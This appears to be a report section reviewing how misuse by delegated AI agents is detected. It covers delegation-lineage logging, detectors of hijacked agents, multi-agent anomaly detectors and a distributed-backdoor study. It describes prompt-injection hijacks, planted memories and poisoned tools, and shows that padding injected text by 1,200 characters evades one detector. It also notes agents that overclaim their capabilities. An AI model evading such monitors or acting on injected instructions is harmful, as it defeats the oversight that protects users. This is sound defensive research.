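No judge that reads only the card can distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one with the same card. Suppose two flight agents publish identical cards, but one is honest and the other secretly copies every passport. The judge has the same probability $q$ of flagging either card, so it catches a share $q$ of such dishonest agents and wrongly flags the same share of the honest ones, which is no better than flagging cards at random. To tell the two agents apart, the orchestrator needs evidence of how they behave, either from tests before it delegates or from records of what each one does with the passport number.

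## Detecting misuse during and after delegation

Records of an agent's actions are useful only if someone can tell which task each action belonged to. Suppose the user's assistant is booking her flight and preparing her expenses at the same time. The log shows that it read her calendar, opened a payslip and emailed a document to an outside address. Sending that email may be a normal part of one task but a leak if done for the other.

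### Identical logs from different delegations

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can't always settle this. It defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent. One delegation may cover many separate bursts of activity. Let $E$ be the set of logged events, $D$ the set of delegations, and $R_{\text{auth}} \subseteq D \times E$ the relation that pairs each event with the delegation it ran under.

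An ordinary log contains $E$, the attributes of each event (such as its time, agent, tool and outcome) and a relation $R_{\text{causal}}$, which shows which event triggered which. Tracing software records these links by giving every call in a connected series the same trace number. The log doesn't contain $R_{\text{auth}}$.

Mishra and Sharad call a system "delegation-observable" if an investigator can recover everything done under any delegation, including the work of sub-agents, without guessing from the timing of events. Their counterexample has two delegations to the same agent and six events:

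| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Read a Slack channel | B |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B |
| 5 | Post to Slack | B |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A |

The paper offers two ways to divide these events between the delegations, by trace or by tool, with everything in Drive going to the first delegation. As printed, the two divisions are the same, because the three Drive events are the three events in trace A. The example works if the second division instead gives the four reads to the first delegation and the post and the write to the second, since the log would look just as it does in the table. There are $2^6 - 2 = 62$ ways to divide six events between two delegations so that each gets at least one, and all 62 fit this log.

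The general proof doesn't depend on the example. It treats logging as a function $F$ that receives the true assignment and discards it. If $L$ stands for everything in the log, and $R$ and $R'$ are two different assignments, then

$$F(L, R) = L = F(L, R').$$

Moving an event from one delegation to the other leaves the log unchanged, so nobody can tell from the log which delegation the event belonged to.

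The proposition nearly restates the assumption that logs don't record delegations. It wouldn't apply if every service logged a unique token number for each delegation. It also doesn't show how often an investigator would guess wrong. An investigator wouldn't have to guess if a user had only one task running all day. Guessing becomes necessary when tasks overlap, agents retry failed steps and sub-agents do part of the work, which is how delegation chains normally operate. Mishra and Sharad argue that session numbers don't solve this, because sub-agents open their own sessions, a retry can start a new one, and a plain number doesn't show which delegation led to which.

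### Delegation identifiers and their lineage

Their remedy is to record the assignment when the action happens. A gateway between the agents and their tools does this in five steps:

1. It intercepts each call and notes the tool, the operation, the resource and the outcome. It doesn't need to read the prompt or the contents.
2. It issues a delegation identifier, or checks an existing one, and ties it to the authenticated person or service that granted the authority.
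3. When one agent hands work to another, it creates a child delegation and records the parent.
4. It translates each tool's own name for an operation into a common verb, such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke".
5. It writes the record. If it can't establish the delegation, it marks the record as unbound instead of leaving the field empty.

Unlike the authorisation brokers described earlier, this gateway doesn't refuse any calls. For the flight booking, its records might look like this:

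| Delegation | Parent | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | None | Orchestrator | Read the user's calendar |
| D2 | D1 | Flight agent | Read fares |
| D3 | D1 | Payment agent | Invoke the transfer agent |
| D4 | D3 | Transfer agent | Invoke a bank payment |
| Unbound | Unknown | Payment agent | Share a document with an outside address |

To find everything done for the booking, an investigator filters for D1 and all its descendants and gets the first four rows. The fifth row may or may not belong to the booking, but the investigator at least knows that the question is open.

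The gateway issues the identifiers itself and treats any label from an agent as a hint, so a hijacked agent can't blame its actions on someone else's delegation just by supplying a false label. A dishonest insider could instead spread a theft over many small delegations. Each would look harmless, but all would still be traceable to the same person.

The table assumes that the travel firm and the payments firm run compatible gateways and pass the parent's identifier along. If the payments firm doesn't take part, the user's side of the record ends at D3.

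### Flagging a task that grows

The same records can show when an agent starts doing new kinds of things. For a delegation $d$, Mishra and Sharad define an envelope, $\mathrm{Env}(d)$, as the set of combinations

$$(\text{tool class},\ \text{verb},\ \text{resource class},\ \text{sensitivity})$$

that occur under $d$ or its descendants. The proposed detector takes the early part of the task as a baseline. It raises a flag if a high-impact combination appears later and the lineage contains no new approval that would explain it.

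Suppose the booking has involved reading a calendar, searching fares and making a payment. A sub-agent then reads the user's payslip and shares it outside. Both actions add a new combination, and the user approved neither, so the detector flags the booking. If the airline had needed a copy of her passport and she had approved sending it, the approval would be in the lineage and the detector would not flag the booking.

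The detector also wouldn't flag a payment of 740 euros, because the envelope doesn't include amounts and the combination is the same as for a payment of 580. An attack that happens early enough becomes part of the baseline. Mishra and Sharad call the detector a sketch and report no detection or false-alarm rates for it.

The records attribute actions but don't show intent. If an injected instruction leads the payment agent to pay a stranger, the payment appears under the user's delegation like any other, and an investigator has to find the injected text elsewhere. The gateway also can't detect traffic that bypasses it. Mishra and Sharad respond that a lack of activity from a tool that agents are supposed to use is itself a clue. This works best where the deployer forces all traffic through the gateway, since otherwise a tool that agents bypassed looks much like one that nobody needed.

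### What the simulation measured

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with three kinds of workflow. They compared three ways of grouping events without delegation identifiers: by trace number, by time window (5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, whichever worked best), and by both together with user, agent and tool. Between 60% and 80% of events had a trace number.

Recall is the share of a delegation's true events that a method puts in the right group. The paper defines ambiguity as the number of different groupings that fit the log, so 1 is ideal. The table gives the median recall, followed by the median ambiguity:

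| Workflow | By trace | By time window | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads in several tools | 6%; 1 | 100%; 169 | 100%; 1,543 |
| Sub-agents | 100%; 1 | 100%; 10,856 | 100%; 107,718 |
| Retries and changes of plan | 4%; 1 | 100%; 130 | 100%; 1,107 |

With delegation identifiers, both measures are perfect by construction for every event that passes through the gateway. The experiment therefore tests only the alternatives.

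The paper doesn't test these methods very well. Recall ignores wrongly included events, so a method that put the whole log into one group would score 100%. The ambiguity figures are also hard to interpret. By the paper's proposition, the number of assignments that fit a log doesn't depend on who is reading it, yet grouping by trace scores a perfect 1 while missing 94% of the events in the first workflow. The paper's text attributes the figure of 10,856 to grouping by trace, but this report follows the paper's results table, which attributes it to the time window.

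One delegation often produces many unconnected traces, with a median of 35 in the first workflow and 55 in the third, so an investigator who follows a single trace will miss most of what happened.

The perfect scores also leave out events that the gateway didn't capture. The simulation assumes that each call has an 80% chance of passing through the gateway. At that rate, the chance of recording every call in a 20-call delegation is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%. In a smaller test with real tool calls, the assumed coverage was 95%, which raises that chance to about 36%.

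In that smaller test, with about 70,000 events, each record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and 95% of calls took at most 0.29 milliseconds longer. Searches ran about as fast as before but were much easier to write, because they needed one to three operations instead of six to fourteen. Both researchers work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for searching logs.

### Detectors that read an agent's actions

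An investigator still needs a reason to open the records. Many research groups have built detectors that read an agent's trace (the tools it called and what they returned) and estimate whether someone has hijacked the agent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, depending on the evaluation, and no evaluation varied its own share.

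They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs, and on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. They measured ranking quality by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are attacks.

| Detector | Tested on | AUROC | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged | Alarms that are real |
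|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | AgentDrift | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the order of calls | AgentDrift | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Same statistical model | AgentDojo | 0.473 | 22.5% | 22.4% | 2.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
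| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

In the first row, 1,000 sessions would include 20 attacks and produce 203 alarms, about 15 of them real. This is the same base-rate problem as in the screening of Agent Cards. The share of alarms that are real also depends on the normal sessions. It would be 3.9% if all of them were harmless runs that resemble attacks, and 11.7% if none were.

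As the third row shows, none of the five detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked runs from the second benchmark, AgentDojo, better than chance, although the same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained within AgentDojo. The detectors had probably learned quirks of the data. Five fixed phrases from the attack texts appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's hijacked runs and in none of its normal ones, so a detector can do very well there by recognising them.

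New tools also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, the statistical model flagged 65.7% of normal runs and the neural network flagged 73.7%. Hiding some names during training kept the neural network's false alarm rate at 7% or below.

An attacker can exploit the statistical model's heavy reliance on the length of the tools' replies. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut the share of attacks the model caught from 77.1% to 3.3%, though the researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled the agent.

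AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, held up better. With this prompt, a language model reads the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It wasn't trained on either benchmark, although Meta may have written the prompt with AgentDojo in mind. Even so, in every row of the table, most of its alarms would be false.

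Detectors also need to see what agents send and receive. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) compared detectors with and without access to this text on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. A model given only tool names, reply lengths and a coded form of the arguments had an AUROC of 0.640. The same type of model, given the text of the arguments and replies, reached 0.917 and wrongly flagged 10.7% of normal sessions. A simpler method reached 0.975 and flagged 7.1%. These results are for tasks that the detectors hadn't seen in training. Attacks that changed only what the agent sent to a tool were hardest to find, and in one run the detector caught 36.8% of them. Swapping the account number in a payment would be an attack of this kind.

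The drift flag may have the same problem, since it doesn't examine contents either. The comparison isn't exact, since Zavrak's data had no labels for sensitive resources.

Detection seems to work much better when the attack leaves an obvious mark. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which several poisoned tools each return one encrypted piece of a harmful program, and an outside component assembles the pieces after the agents finish. The detector read 2,082 runs step by step and flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps remaining. It also flagged about 1% of the runs without any injected pieces. It relied largely on the length and randomness of the encrypted text, and it flagged attacks later when the researchers disguised these features.

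*AgentShield* (2026) uses decoys to detect attacks by what an agent does rather than by the wording of the attack. Across more than 6,800 runs, it caught 90.7% to 100% of successful attacks on commercial models, but only 25.8% to 36.5% of all attempts. The second range is lower because at least 90% of the attempts failed without any added defence, and an agent that ignores an injection does nothing for a decoy to catch. An attempt to confirm the results on InjecAgent failed because current models refused nearly all of its attacks.

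All these detectors depend on a complete trace. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that an agent's own account of its actions can omit what its helper scripts do, so it observes the agent from outside its process.

### Detectors that read messages between agents

Other detectors look for compromised agents within a group. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each round of conversation into a graph, with agents as points and messages as the lines between them. It converts the text into lists of numbers and feeds them to a neural network trained on examples of attacked groups. If the network flags an agent, the system blocks that agent's outgoing messages.

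Labelled attacks are scarce in practice, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector using only normal conversations and artificial anomalies, created by adding noise to the numbers that represent them. The paper tested BlindGuard and G-Safeguard on an unfamiliar attack that plants false memories. BlindGuard's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.79. G-Safeguard's was between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when it had trained on attacks of that type.

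In these tests, exactly three agents were compromised, and the detector always flagged the three most suspicious. A real deployer doesn't know how many agents are compromised. A detector that always flags three would wrongly flag three agents in every group with no compromised agents.

In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured false alarms directly. Their own system, AcMAS, compares the internal activity of each agent's model with its activity in normal runs and does not use the messages. They tested false tool results, planted memories and attacks written to look like ordinary requests, with up to 40% of agents compromised.

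| Detector | Honest agents flagged when all agents work in rounds | Honest agents flagged when each works at its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 30–35% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 4–6% | 5–7% |

The second column is closer to a flight booking, where the payment agent waits for an offer and then acts alone. The competing systems' results varied a lot between runs, and Xu and colleagues have a stake in their own system, but the differences are large.

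*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives one reason message graphs miss stealthy attacks. The graphs compress an agent's whole reply into one list of numbers, and a malicious instruction may be only a few words of that reply. One sentence added to a long flight offer, for example, would barely change the numbers.

AcMAS needs access to each model's internals. A company can arrange that for open models on its own machines, but the orchestrator can't inspect the travel firm's model. Xu and colleagues also leave open how AcMAS would handle an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour slowly to avoid detection.

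Isolating a flagged agent can prevent the system from finishing its task. In the flight example, isolating the payment agent would stop both the theft and the booking. In a question-answering task with five specialised agents, isolation reduced the share of runs that produced any final answer from 96% to 68%. AcMAS instead pushes the model's internal activity back towards normal, and 96% of runs produced a final answer.

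### Agent identifiers and incident records

The idea of labelling agents so that someone can be held accountable for them is older than A2A. Alan Chan and colleagues developed it in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer, partly to help people report and investigate incidents. It already used the term "agent card" for the information attached to an identifier.

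*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) applied the idea to particular running instances, and noted that a name in a request doesn't prove who sent it because any attacker can copy the name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed that if an agent splits a harmful task among sub-agents, an identifier could link their separate actions to the agent that created them. Mishra and Sharad's lineage records are a concrete way to do this, and the gateway's binding addresses the problem of copied names.

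A common identifier would also let companies combine their incident records. If a bank refused a suspicious payment from an agent and an airline had a complaint about the same agent, they could connect the two incidents. In the WorkOS case, the company learned whose agent had copied its records only because the owner wrote in.

### What detection offers against each failure

| Failure | Prevention | Interruption | Attribution | Deterrence |
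|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Little, unless a check runs before the handover | Possible if the impostor behaves unusually | Shows which login acted, but not who stole it | Weak if new identities are cheap |
| Capability spoofing | Little | Unlikely, since poor work looks like ordinary work | Good for poor results, poor for hidden functions | Potentially strong for firms with a reputation |
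| Constraint bypass | Only if the monitor can hold an action | Good for long tasks, poor for single payments | Strong for everything that passes the gateway | Strong for insiders and known firms |

Detection is weakest against the first harm in an impersonation. By the time the false travel firm behaves oddly, it already has the user's passport number. Afterwards, the user's company can use the lineage to find which delegation sent the number and to what address, which helps it warn other customers. But the lineage doesn't identify an attacker who used a stolen login.

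Capability spoofing can be hard to see in a trace. If a flight agent falsely claims to search every airline but searches only one, its trace may look just like that of an agent that searched them all and found nothing cheaper. Hidden copying happens inside the travel firm, where the user's gateway can't observe it. Scanning the code of tools before use doesn't reliably catch this misuse either, since *MalTool* (2026) found that existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

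Records are more useful over many bookings. In Mittal's model, a patient provider stops overclaiming once callers catch it in more than about 5% of periods. Few callers could catch overclaiming that often alone, but a group might by pooling results under an identifier that the provider couldn't easily replace.

Constraint bypass leaves the best evidence, because the forbidden action usually has to pass through a tool. If a record shows that an agent paid 740 euros when the user had authorized only 600, she can demand her money back without proving that anyone attacked the agent. The record must include both the amount and the limit, but the minimal set of fields in Mishra and Sharad's design doesn't include them.

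### Privacy, cost and speed

The most effective detectors need access to the most data. A monitor can't find a swapped account number unless it can see account numbers, and a company that stores every agent's messages for this purpose creates an attractive target for attackers. Delegation records without message contents are less sensitive, but they still show which files a person's agents opened and whom they contacted. Chan and colleagues also warn that identifiers could help attackers single out particular agents and their users. A reasonable compromise might be to keep delegation records for all actions, but to keep message contents only for irreversible ones and only for a short time.

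These methods vary widely in speed and expense. The delegation gateway adds less than a third of a millisecond to most calls, and AcMAS checks a response in under four milliseconds. AlignmentCheck calls a language model at every step. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small specialised model, is over 17 times faster than using a language model as the judge. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) saves money by using fixed rules to pick out the few actions that a language model should examine. The largest burden may be on people's time, because the statistical model raises about 188 false alarms per 1,000 sessions.

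Fast detection matters most for payments. Zavrak's detector and most of those tested by Abbasi and colleagues score a session after it ends, which is fine for an audit but too late to stop a transfer. The backdoor study had twelve steps of warning because nothing harmful happened until the run was over. A payment agent can do harm in a single call, and the bank may not be able to reverse the payment.

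A monitor can prevent that loss only if it examines the payment while it is still pending. *Efficient Auditing* does this for the actions its rules select, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) blocks calls that don't fit known legitimate patterns, partly by tracking whether each value came from the user or from an untrusted source. Detection then becomes a form of enforcement, and false alarms delay real customers. If AlignmentCheck's false-alarm rates on AgentDojo carried over, a payment firm that held every flagged booking for review would hold about one legitimate booking in 26 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one in six with Llama 3.3 70B. Some fares would expire before anyone reviewed the bookings.
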